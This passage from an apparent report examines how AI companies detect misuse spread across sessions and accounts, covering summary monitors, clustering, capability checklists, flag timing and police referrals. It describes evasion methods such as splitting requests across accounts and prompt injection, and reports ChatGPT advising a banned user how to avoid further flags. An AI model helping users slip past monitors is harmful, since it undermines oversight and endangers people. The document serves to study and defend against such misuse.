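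Summaries can also reveal harms that nobody listed in advance. Anthropic instructs the model to flag plainly harmful use even if the guidance doesn't mention it, and this instruction led the system to flag attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives. Apart from the activity of known red-teamers, the most harmful real use that Sumers and colleagues report was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

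Anthropic's safety staff compared summaries of single exchanges with the originals and rated 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to judge harm. Both figures include summaries graded "mostly" accurate or complete, which could have minor deficiencies. These are good results for detecting a click farm, since a few bad summaries among hundreds won't hide it, but they are less reassuring for detecting a plan spread over a handful of exchanges. If each summary has a 98% chance of being complete enough and errors are independent, the chance that all five summaries of a five-part plan are complete enough is about 90%.

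The quality of the reports is harder to measure. Reviewers read each report first and, if they agreed that it indicated a possible violation, then read the cited exchanges and a random sample of others. Sumers and colleagues found the reports highly reliable in practice but give no precision or recall. Like any review of flagged cases, the procedure is also much better at finding false alarms than missed violations.

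An outside test of summarization produced lower figures, though on a different task. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents 52 malicious computer tasks and had language models monitor them. Across four monitors and nine agents, the monitors caught an average of 77% of the malicious tasks. They had more evidence than many real monitors would, because they could read the user's instruction and the agent's written reasoning as well as its commands. On ordinary harmful prompts, the same monitors mostly caught more than 90%. An agent's commands can be ambiguous, since copying pictures into another folder, for example, could be part of a backup or a theft.

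Tian and colleagues then tried Anthropic's two-stage method, which improved detection by up to 13%, or at most about seven of the 52 tasks. The newer of the two monitors tested gained more. But each test covered one task in one session, so the result shows that summaries help a monitor interpret a long series of actions but doesn't show that they help it connect sessions. The accuracy figure also leaves out false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would score 100%.

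### Groups of similar conversations

Hierarchical summarization usually examines one user at a time, so it can miss a scheme in which hundreds of accounts each do a little. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, in *Clio*, describe, compares conversations across many users. A language model first notes certain features of each conversation, such as its topic or the task the user wanted done. Software turns one of these descriptions into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the conversations into groups. It chooses the centres of the groups to make this total as small as it can:

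total = Σ |x_i − c_i|²

Here x_i is the embedding of conversation i, and c_i is its nearest centre. The algorithm assigns every conversation to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups barely change. A language model then gives each group a title and a summary and arranges the groups into broader categories, so an analyst can start with a few dozen headings and work down to thousands of narrow ones.

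Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Clio assigned 94% of 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics to the right category. Its accuracy fell to 84% on synthetic conversations about troubling subjects, partly because the model that wrote them had been evasive.

Clio has found coordinated accounts that checks of single conversations would have missed. In one case, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the coordination between the accounts did. In another, many accounts used the same complicated prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. A third investigation found accounts reselling access to Claude. Several of these schemes varied their format enough to evade a search for matching text, but Clio still grouped their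 conversations because it compares meaning.

A group of similar conversations is only a lead, because it can include innocent users. Anthropic takes no automatic action based on Clio's groups alone, and authorised staff review a suspicious group before the company removes any accounts. Staff can also use the groups to check other monitors. Tamkin and colleagues compared Clio's groups with the flags from Anthropic's classifiers and found that the classifiers often wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters and requests for help with a CV.

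Clio is good at finding spam networks but, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge, poor at finding rare behaviour. It is unlikely to find a careful individual, because a single dangerous conversation doesn't form a group, and the parts of a split request may concern different subjects and land in different groups. Sampling makes this worse. If a run covers a random tenth of all conversations and someone has spread a plan over five, the chance that the run includes all five is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, and the chance that it includes none is about 59%.

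### Notes for the next conversation

OpenAI's "safety summaries", announced in May 2026, carry information forward for a different purpose, to inform the model that answers the user. If someone describes suicidal thoughts in one conversation and asks an ordinary-looking question about medicines in the next, ChatGPT can take the earlier conversation into account and might decline to give certain details or direct the person to support.

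A safety summary is a short factual note about earlier context that bears on a serious risk. A model trained for safety reasoning writes the note. OpenAI keeps it for a limited time and uses it only when it is relevant to a serious concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when the system should write a note, how much earlier context may matter and how long ChatGPT should consider that context. The notes currently cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI may later try similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

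The announcement reports these improvements in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

The first row reflects better training and policies for recognising risk within a conversation, while the second involves information from earlier conversations. All four figures are relative changes on OpenAI's own tests, which it designed around difficult cases. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. Because no rate can exceed 100%, a relative gain of 52% is possible only if the earlier rate was below about 66%. This means that before the update, ChatGPT failed to give the intended response in at least a third of those hard cases. The announcement doesn't include the rate after the update, which would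 matter more to someone deciding whether to rely on it.

OpenAI also rated the notes in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because an error in a note can affect several later conversations, and the user may not know why the answers have become more guarded. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes.

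### A list of what each user has obtained

Summaries and notes depend on a model's judgement of what is worth keeping. Isak and Dressman (2026) argue in *Magnet* that this judgement comes too early, because a harmless-looking piece of work may become significant only when the same user obtains another piece weeks later. Their system therefore keeps a checklist of the capabilities that each kind of attack requires, as identified by experts, and a language model checks which of them the AI's output provided in a session. The model does not receive the user's messages, on the theory that users can disguise their intentions more easily than the content of the output they obtain.

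Each session produces a list of zeros and ones, v, with one position for each capability. Magnet combines a user's sessions with a logical OR, which gives 1 if any of its inputs is 1:

V = v_1 OR v_2 OR … OR v_n

Suppose an attack requires five capabilities, A to E, and the operator has set the threshold at half of them.

| Session | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
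| 17 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| User's record after session 41 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Magnet flags the user at session 41, when the user has three of the five capabilities. Session 18 changes nothing because the user already had A, and neither do the many harmless sessions in between. This avoids a weakness of the running sum, which harmless messages can bring back down. The flag is also easy for a reviewer to interpret because it lists the capabilities, and the sessions can supply the evidence.

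Isak and Dressman compared three detectors on 336 scenarios, about half of them attacks. All three used the same language model and list of capabilities. One judged each session separately. Another used a compressed history, adapted from Azarafrooz's ranked memory, which kept the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known attacks. The counts below are based on a split of 168 attacks and 168 harmless cases, which fits the published percentages.

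| Detector | Attacks caught, of 168 | Recall | Precision | False flags, of 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 | 44.6% | 96.2% | 3 |
| Compressed history | 121 | 72.0% | 94.5% | 7 |
| Magnet | 126 | 75.0% | 95.5% | 6 |

Both methods of linking sessions, shown in the last two rows, catch far more attacks than the method in the first row, but they also raise a few more false flags. Magnet catches only five more attacks than the compressed history, a difference that could easily be chance.

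A second experiment gives a better reason to prefer the checklist. Isak and Dressman repeated the messages of one attack session many times, so that the copies competed for the 20 places in the compressed history. With 25 copies, the compressed-history detector's recall fell from 59% to 43%, while Magnet's fell from 73% to 66%. Magnet's recall was never below 62% at any number of copies. However, the compressed-history detector's results were erratic, reaching 71% with 15 copies, and each came from a sample of only 100 attacks. Adding harmless sessions made little difference to any of the detectors.

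As with other balanced tests, the precision would be much lower in deployment. Six false flags in 168 harmless cases is a rate of about 3.6%. If one user in 10,000 were assembling an attack and the rates stayed the same, roughly one flag in 480 would be correct. Real traffic might produce fewer false flags, since some of the harmless test cases were failed attack attempts.

Long use pushes in the other direction, because a logical OR never forgets a mistake. Suppose the language model wrongly sets a given position to 1 in 0.5% of harmless sessions, independently each time. After n sessions, the chance that the position is wrongly set is

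1 − (1 − 0.005)^n

The table applies this to the five-part attack above, assuming that errors in the five positions are also independent.

| Harmless sessions | One given capability wrongly set | At least three of five wrongly set |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 22% | 7.6% |
| 200 | 63% | 74% |

New users would rarely trigger a false flag, but most daily users eventually would. Correct entries can also accumulate from innocent use. A web developer may build a login page in one session and write code that sends email in another, and both might be on a list of components for fraud.

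An operator could let entries expire, but then a patient user could wait them out. Requiring the same capability to appear in two sessions would reduce errors but miss anyone who needs it only once. The most promising fix is probably to treat a Magnet flag as the first stage of a cascade, in which a stronger model then rereads the sessions that set each entry. The operator would have to keep the text of those sessions, or at least the relevant passages.

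Magnet also finds only attacks that an expert has already divided into parts, and the study covered only two kinds. An unfamiliar attack does not appear on the list, but a model might detect it from Anthropic's summaries.

### When one person uses many accounts

Magnet keeps its record by user ID, and the study assumes an attacker who uses only one, but real users often use several. Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors* describes Russian-speaking malware developers who opened accounts with temporary email addresses and used each for a single ChatGPT session, making small improvements to their program each time. A separate checklist for each account would have covered only one session.

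To link such accounts, a provider needs signals that are harder to replace than an email address. Isak and Dressman suggest payment details, device characteristics, login tokens and network addresses. Anthropic used some of these in the largest case that a provider has described in detail. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They aimed to use Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. Many of the prompts looked like ordinary requests for data analysis, but variations of the same prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. Some accounts also shared payment methods or sent their requests in coordinated bursts. Anthropic used network addresses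 and request metadata to attribute the campaigns to the three companies, and other firms confirmed the attribution in some cases.

The case is partly encouraging, because the operators needed a high volume of exchanges, and that volume made their accounts conspicuous. The average was more than 650 exchanges per account. But one reseller of access ran over 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed these requests with those of unrelated customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them. Someone who needs only a few answers from four or five accounts would leave much less of a pattern to detect.

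Evidence from outside the provider can connect accounts when the prompts alone would not. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed research institute in Israel. Investigators followed the posts to the institute's website, accounts on five platforms and Telegram channels aimed at several countries. One ChatGPT user had generated logos for a dozen of these channels and repeatedly asked for summaries of their activity in Russian. Another had written German posts for one of them. OpenAI banned the whole cluster of accounts, which had reached ChatGPT through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

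Most of the operation did not appear in ChatGPT's logs. The articles on the website did not come from OpenAI's models, and 34 of the 36 that OpenAI examined were copies of work published elsewhere. A request for a cheerful post about a think tank looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know that the think tank is a front. This kind of linking depends on human investigators who can look for evidence elsewhere on the internet, so it takes time and works better against a long-running campaign than a brief attack.

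Even a banned user can return unnoticed. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that in June 2025 the company had shut down a ChatGPT account belonging to the person who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge attack. OpenAI has a system for recognising banned users who open new accounts, but the company discovered this person's second account only after their name became public. O'Leary promised to strengthen the system and prioritise the highest-risk offenders.

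Looser matching would catch more returning users, but it would also link strangers. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts, so a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs. A matching rule that wrongly linked only one pair in a billion would still create 500 false links. A shared network address is a particularly weak signal, since everybody in an office or a student residence may have the same one. False links also make the OR problem worse. If a record treated fifty colleagues with four harmless sessions each as one person, it would contain 200 sessions and reach the 63% in the table within days.

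Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, proved that requests alone cannot show whether accounts with no visible connection are pooling their answers, because the provider's records would be identical if the accounts belonged to strangers. They recommend measures that add information or friction, such as reliable identity checks or a cost for each new identity. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) reports experiments in which a monitor that looked for harmful clusters among many users' requests reduced misuse, but decomposition still often evaded it.

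The gap is wider when people use more than one company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that this has become more common, citing a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for another company's model. OpenAI could examine the prompts but not the videos. Anthropic now shares technical indicators from distillation campaigns with other AI companies and cloud providers. These help when two companies face the same group, but they don't let either company see the other's conversations.

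### What the companies keep

Every method of linking sessions requires a company to keep data about users, most of whom have done nothing wrong. A compressed record can be at least as sensitive as the conversation it came from. A note that a user has discussed suicide in three conversations is easier to find and misuse than the same facts scattered through months of chat. Anthropic therefore applies the same access controls to its hierarchical summaries as to the original text.

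Clio protects privacy more strongly in general research than in safety work. In research runs, the model leaves private details out of its summaries, the system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any group whose description still contains private information. Tamkin and colleagues tested this on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with 1.5% of the summaries. An automated auditor that had been 98% accurate on a separate test found none in the final group descriptions.

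Safety runs drop two of these protections, the minimum group size and the final removal step, and staff can trace the results back to individual accounts. They do so because a minimum size would hide a small group of coordinated accounts, and investigators cannot act against an account they cannot identify. Anthropic restricts these results to a small number of authorised staff. It also excludes certain customers from Clio, including trusted organisations whose data it has agreed not to retain. This better protects their privacy but makes any misuse inside those organisations harder to find.

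Limits on retention involve the same trade-off. OpenAI says only that safety summaries are kept for a "limited" time. Anthropic requires 30-day storage of all traffic to its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5 on Google's cloud. A Hacker News thread started by lebovic, *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, quotes the company's assurances that it will not use this data to train new models or for any purpose other than safety, and that it logs human access. One commenter objected that Anthropic promises deletion after 30 days only in "almost all cases", and that for programmers who use agents, "all traffic" can include their entire codebase. The objection is reasonable, because customers cannot easily evaluate an exception whose conditions are not stated.

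For business products that save conversations, Anthropic normally removes a deleted conversation from its storage systems within 30 days. But if its automated systems flag a conversation as a violation, it may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Anthropic sets the same limits for consumers. When real violations are rare, most flags can be false, so many of the people whose conversations are kept longest may have broken no rule. After two years, the score may remain without the text, and a reviewer who found it on someone's account could not check whether the classifier had been right.

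## Whether an alarm leads to action in time

A correct flag prevents harm only if the response comes soon enough. Reactive monitoring, which acts only after a suspicious signal has appeared, works when

time to detect + time to review + time to act < time until the harm occurs

with all times counted from the first suspicious signal. The figures in this table are illustrations.

| Situation | Detect | Review | Act | Time until harm | In time? |
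|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent about to send out stolen data, automatic block | 1 second | none | under 1 second | 5 seconds | Yes |
| Same agent, a person decides | 1 second | 20 minutes | under 1 second | 5 seconds | No |
| User planning violence over several weeks, a person decides | 2 days | 1 day | 1 day | 30 days | Yes |

A 20-minute review is far too slow to stop an agent, but a review that takes a whole day may be fast enough to stop a plan that takes weeks. A company can also pause the agent while a person reviews the flag. The agent then can't move any data during the review, but every harmless run that triggers a flag also has to wait 20 minutes.

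### The harm window

Most evaluations count a flag on a harmful run as correct no matter when it is raised. Pramod and colleagues, whose comparison of session monitors was discussed earlier, also measured the timing. They tested 17 monitor configurations on their October 2026 benchmark of about 6,200 synthetic agent runs. Each harmful run has a harm window, which starts at the agent's first harmful commitment and ends when the harmful goal is completed. Only the first flag counts, because in deployment it would end the run. That flag is early if it comes before the window, timely if it comes inside it, and late if it comes after.

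In one of their examples, a user splits a plan to steal employees' passwords into ordinary-looking requests and mixes in unrelated ones. The run has 72 messages, numbered from 0.

| Message | What the agent does | A first flag here is |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Drafts an email that poses as the IT department | Early |
| 25 | Commits to sending it to employees | Timely (the window opens) |
| 32 | Sends the first emails | Timely |
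| 44 | Saves the replies in a file | Timely |
| 67 | Commits to sending the stolen data to an outside address | Timely |
| 68 | Sends the data | Timely (the window closes) |
| 71 | Ends the run | Late |

Most windows are shorter than this one. The median window is 10 messages for decomposition and only 2 for prompt injection, where the agent announces the planted task in one message and starts it in the next.

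The table below compares the ordinary score (the recall given earlier) with the timed score (the share of harmful runs whose first flag fell inside the window). As before, the monitors could flag at most 10% of harmless runs.

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Decomposition, ordinary | Decomposition, timed | Prompt injection, timed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% | 62.4% |
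| The full history | The intent of all the tasks together | 95.6% | 16.6% | no usable threshold |
| The full history | The agent's current action | 94.3% | 43.3% | 94.9% |
| Relevant quotations from the history | The quoted passages | 93.2% | 49.5% | 90.0% |

On decomposition, the Gemma 4 monitor with the highest ordinary score has the lowest timed score. Even the best of the four Gemma 4 monitors raised its first flag inside the window in only about half of the runs. The best configuration built on Qwen3.6 reached 53.8%.

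The timed scores are also optimistic, because they use whichever permitted threshold gave the best timing on the test itself. An operator has to choose a threshold in advance. When Pramod and colleagues did this, using a separate set of harmless runs, the first flags on decomposition fell as follows:

| Monitor | Early | Timely | Late | Never flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current message, judging the action | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% |
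| Full history, judging intent | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| Full history, judging the action | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Relevant quotations | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% |

Nearly all the badly timed flags are early. A monitor catches more attacks when it has the full history, but under this stricter test it places fewer first flags in the window than a monitor that reads one message at a time.

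Alarms are much better timed on prompt injection because the harm begins abruptly. The agent is doing what the user asked, reads the planted instruction, and either obeys or ignores it, so there is little suspicious preparation to flag. A larger monitor also helps. Across four sizes of the same model, the timed score on prompt injection of the monitor that judges the agent's current action rose from 25.6% at 2 billion parameters to 94.2% at 27 billion. On decomposition, it rose only from 46.9% to 52.0%, so a bigger model is unlikely to fix the timing there.

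More reasoning doesn't reliably help either. Pramod and colleagues compared four monitoring prompts with versions that asked for step-by-step reasoning before the score. With Gemma 4, reasoning used 49 to 80 times as many output tokens and raised the AUC by at most 0.036. With Qwen3.6, the AUC fell slightly with all four prompts. A monitor also has little time to write out its reasoning if the agent will act within seconds.

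### When the agent refuses

A monitor may also flag a run in which the agent goes on to refuse the harmful step. Pramod and colleagues made copies of the harmful decomposition runs that were identical up to the first harmful step, where the agent refused. Monitors that judge the agent's action still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies on most models, although their thresholds were set to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless runs. Almost all of these flags came before the refusal, in response to the agent's preparatory steps.

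Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent never did anything harmful. This is reasonable for a monitor that decides whether to stop an agent, since a reviewer who opens such a case spends time on an attack that has already failed. But the user asked for something harmful and might try again with another model or in another session. A company that monitors accounts would probably want a record of the attempt, even if nobody has to look at it immediately.

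### Whether an early flag is an error

In the password example, a flag at message 14 would prevent every harmful step but earn no credit. A flag at message 67 would earn full credit, although by then the agent would have sent the emails and collected the passwords. This scoring seems backwards if the aim is prevention.

There is a case for giving early flags no credit, because a monitor that interrupts an agent at the first hint of trouble makes the agent much less useful, and an early flag may be a lucky guess. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags. Eighteen fell on preparation, such as drafting the deceptive email or searching for a target's login details. Two fell on steps that were already harmful but had been mislabelled, and one had no basis in the run. They conclude that the timed score is a lower bound on detection, and the evidence supports that conclusion.

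Some of the early flags also result from how the benchmark counts them. The monitor that judges intent reads the user's messages as well as the agent's, so it often flags a harmful request one message before the agent acts on it. Counting only its flags on the agent's messages raised its timed score from 16.6% to 41.0%. The start of the window is also uncertain. Language models labelled it, and in the 40 runs labelled twice, the two labels matched exactly only 67.5% of the time. Opening the window four messages earlier raised the best score from 49.5% to 63.3%.

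But an early flag rests on weaker evidence. At message 14, the agent has written an email asking staff to respond to a fake security notice, which a company's own security team would also write to train employees. When Pramod and colleagues lowered the limit on false positives from 10% to 2%, five of six combinations of main monitor and attack type had no usable threshold. With the 10% limit, about one harmless run in ten would fail if every flag stopped the agent.

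Whether an early flag is a mistake therefore depends on the response to it. An early flag is a good reason to pause the agent, ask the user to confirm, or have a stronger monitor reread the run, but a poor reason to close the account. It may also be the only kind of flag a person can act on in time. Two messages can pass in seconds, so a flag inside a prompt injection window is timely only if software acts on it before the tool call runs.

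### The possible responses

When a monitor raises a flag, the company can choose among responses that differ in how quickly they work, what harm they can still prevent, and how much they burden users who have done nothing wrong.

| Response | What it can still prevent | Cost to a harmless user |
|---|---|---|
| Block the answer or action | This answer or action | A missing answer or an unfinished task |
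| Answer cautiously | The most dangerous details | A vaguer answer |
| End the chat | Further help in this conversation | A lost conversation |
| Warn the user | Repeated misuse, if the user fears losing access | Worry or annoyance |
| Suspend the account | Further help for a limited time | No access for that time |
| Ban the account | Further help through this account | No access unless an appeal succeeds |
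| Notify a parent or contact | Harm outside the chat, if that person can help | Exposure of a private matter |
| Refer the case to the police | Harm outside the chat, if the police can act | A police visit, or arrest |

Software can immediately carry out the responses at the top of the table, such as stopping an answer midway or using the safety summaries described earlier, which are meant to make answers more cautious. The company doesn't have to decide what kind of person the user is. But these responses can only withhold the model's help, which matters less when the user can do harm without it, as someone who already has a weapon might.

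A warning can backfire because it tells a malicious user what the monitor noticed. A ban removes access to the model, but if the user opens another account, the company may lose the history that made the first account look dangerous.

OpenAI has recently added responses between refusing a request and banning the user. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in October 2026 that ChatGPT would be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming another person. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. A pause is easier to reverse than a ban, so OpenAI can reasonably pause an account on weaker evidence.

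The same announcement included limits that don't depend on an alarm. ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks, whatever their age or reason for asking, and will withhold practical information about weapons from teenagers even if a question looks harmless. These limits avoid the problem of timing because nobody has to detect a threat first. But every user with a legitimate question, such as a student writing about a historical attack, also gets less information.

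### From automated flag to investigation

For serious cases, most of the time goes into human decisions. In its April 2026 account of community safety, OpenAI describes a sequence with three main stages:

1. Automated systems search for signs of a violation. They include classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms and hash matching.
2. Trained reviewers dismiss the flag, give it a low priority, find a violation or escalate the case.
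3. A small number of cases that suggest serious harm in the real world go to a deeper investigation, which uses structured criteria to assess the overall risk.

If the reviewers find a serious enough violation, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately. It may also ban the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. OpenAI reviews appeals.

Each stage reduces the number of false alarms but adds delay and another chance to drop a real case. Suppose the automated systems flag 90% of dangerous accounts, reviewers escalate 80% of those, and investigators refer 70% of the escalated accounts to the police. The police would then learn of roughly 50% of the dangerous accounts (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7). If the automated systems flagged every dangerous account, that share would rise only to 56%. OpenAI's description includes neither the actual rates nor time limits for the stages.

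OpenAI may similarly notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's if its systems and human reviewers detect possible acute distress. The notice, sent by email, text message or push notification, contains only what a parent needs to support the teenager, and parents cannot read the conversations. Since July 2026, OpenAI has also told these parents when it removes a teenager from ChatGPT for breaking its rules on violence, according to *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026). The company announced in April that adults would be able to name a trusted contact.

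### Parental alerts that never came

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) describes a test of these notices that the child-advocacy organisation Common Sense Media published in October 2026. The testers posed as teenagers and sent 450 prompts, including ones about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 251 of the prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline number. The parents' accounts received two alerts, one about suicide and self-harm and one about disordered eating, and neither was repeated as the sensitive conversations continued.

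Two alerts in 450 prompts does not mean recall was 0.4%, because one alert can cover many prompts from the same account, and a message that calls for a hotline number may not justify contacting a parent. A separate test is more worrying because no parent received an alert. The researchers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked them to parents, and held conversations about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating that lasted up to an hour.

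OpenAI disputes the findings and says much of the testing took place before its family controls had fully launched. It also says that linking two accounts can take several hours because it has to check that the adult is the parent. Once the accounts are linked, it has committed to sending alerts in less than an hour. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for more than three hours and produced no alerts.

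The identity check is sensible, since connecting a distressed teenager to the wrong adult could be dangerous. But the delay it adds should count toward the time to act, and a family that links accounts during a crisis may get no protection for the first few hours. The one-hour commitment is also long compared with the conversations in the test, so an alert sent 55 minutes after the first clear warning sign would meet the commitment but could arrive after the conversation had ended.

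Outsiders cannot tell at which stage these alerts failed. The monitor may have missed the conversations, a reviewer may have decided that they did not show acute distress, or the notification system may not have been active yet. Common Sense Media found that alerts seemed to depend partly on an account's earlier conversations, not only on how serious the messages were. If so, the monitor may have needed more history than a new account could provide. Using past behaviour is a reasonable way to reduce false alarms, but a teenager may already need help in their first conversation about suicide.

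### A ban seven months before an attack

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier without telling the police, as news organisations reported later that month. OpenAI confirmed the ban and said that staff had considered referring the account to the police (CP24, *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*, 2026). The police confirmed that the company contacted them after the attack (Vancouver Sun, *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT*).

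According to O'Leary's letter to Canada's AI minister, an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers then considered whether it had broken the rules and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but found no "credible and imminent planning", its condition for a referral. Some of the company's safety staff had wanted to alert the police, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026).

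Detection and review of this first account were finished more than seven months before the attack, so a more accurate classifier or a faster reviewer would have changed nothing. If anything failed, it was the decision about what to do with a correct flag. O'Leary writes that OpenAI would refer the same account today under its revised criteria, which amounts to saying that the old threshold was too high. A referral might still not have prevented the attack, since that would have depended on what the police could find and lawfully do based on chat logs from the previous June.

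The attacker's second account, which OpenAI did not find until after the attack, is a different problem. Mother Jones journalist Mark Follman later reviewed large parts of both accounts' histories. According to Vennavally-Rao's summary of his findings, the attacker told ChatGPT about the ban, and the chatbot explained why the system had flagged the earlier content and suggested ways to avoid another flag. The attacker was still using the second account on the day of the attack.

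Follman asked OpenAI whether its systems had ever flagged the second account and, if so, what the company did about it. As of September 2026, he had not received an answer. Either the monitors missed months of violent conversations or the company failed for a second time to act on a warning, and these failures need different remedies. In either case, OpenAI had failed to link the account to a user it had already banned. A reviewer who knew about that ban would have had a much stronger reason to escalate.

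### Referrals that led to arrests

OpenAI has since made far more referrals, or at least begun to publish a count. It made more than 200 to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots. But Rijo notes that it gave no figure for any earlier quarter, no breakdown by country or type of threat, and no count of arrests or charges. Without these, the total could reflect better detection, a lower threshold, more users or more violence. The figure also doesn't show how many referrals were mistaken.

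OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 child-safety reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a quarter, which is roughly 300 times the number of police referrals. An abusive image is itself evidence of a crime, and US law requires companies to report any such images they become aware of. Reporting a conversation about violence usually requires predicting what someone will do, and OpenAI decides for itself when the prediction is strong enough to report.

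One of the two cases OpenAI cited to support its claim involves a farmer in Brazil. Over two months, he allegedly used ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

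If the allegations are true, the referral may have saved a child's life. But the arrest was around 20 June, counting back 54 days from his release, so the referral was not one of the 200 made between July and September. The lawyer's objection also deserves an answer, because a message can look like a plan when it was a response to something the chatbot had proposed. OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to assess the whole interaction for that reason, and investigators need the same context.

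Anthropic's monitoring led to an arrest in Florida. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a woman who allegedly told Claude that she planned to "shoot up" a nearby sheriff's office. Anthropic's software flagged the conversation, an employee reviewed it, and the company judged the threat credible and informed the local police. She faces a felony charge of making a written threat of violence.

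In this case, every stage from detection to action worked as intended. It is much less clear whether this prevented an attack, because the charge concerns what the woman wrote and does not require proof that she would have carried it out. Wilkins gives no times for the conversation, the flag or the call to the police, so the case also does not show how fast the process is. According to the sheriff, the woman said she had used Claude like a diary. Many people probably use chatbots this way, and some of them write about doing things they would never do.

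### How early to tell the police

The case for earlier referral begins with the fact that AI companies currently set their own rules. In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada’s AI Accountability Gap*, Giansante argues that Canada should create a legal duty to report. Banks must report transactions linked to money laundering or terrorist financing, and health professionals have reporting obligations when a patient poses a serious threat. AI companies have no comparable duty and face no consequences if they set the threshold for referral too high. Giansante expects this to favour inaction and considers voluntary promises made after an attack an inadequate substitute for a legal duty.

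If a company waits until violence is imminent, the police may also have too little time to respond. The agent runs had the same problem, since the clearest evidence came near the end. If the company had alerted the police in June 2025, they would have had months to talk to the attacker's family and check for weapons in the home. OpenAI's current criteria no longer require a user to mention the target, the means and the timing, but the risk must still be imminent.

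The civil-liberties objection is that earlier referrals are more likely to involve people who would never have hurt anyone. As shown earlier, precision is low when real cases are rare, and human review raises it only as far as the evidence allows. Suppose, again for illustration, that reviewers examine 10,000 accounts that discuss violence, and ten of the users would go on to attack someone.

| Rule | Accounts referred | Future attackers among them | Other people |
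|---|---|---|---|
| Refer when violence looks imminent | 200 | 4 | 196 |
| Refer on serious warning signs | 2,000 | 8 | 1,992 |

The looser rule identifies four more attackers and sends the police the names of 1,796 more people who would have harmed nobody, or 449 for each additional attacker. Many people would accept that if a referral led to a short, polite visit from someone trained in mental health, but far fewer would if it led to 54 days in custody. The choice of threshold therefore depends heavily on what the police do with a referral, which differs between countries and isn't under an AI company's control.

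Earlier referral could also make people less willing to write about violent thoughts. Some would lose a way of working through them, and others might move to a model on their own computer, where no company would detect even the clearest warning signs. The size of this effect is unknown, but it is a reason to judge a looser rule by more than the attacks it might catch.

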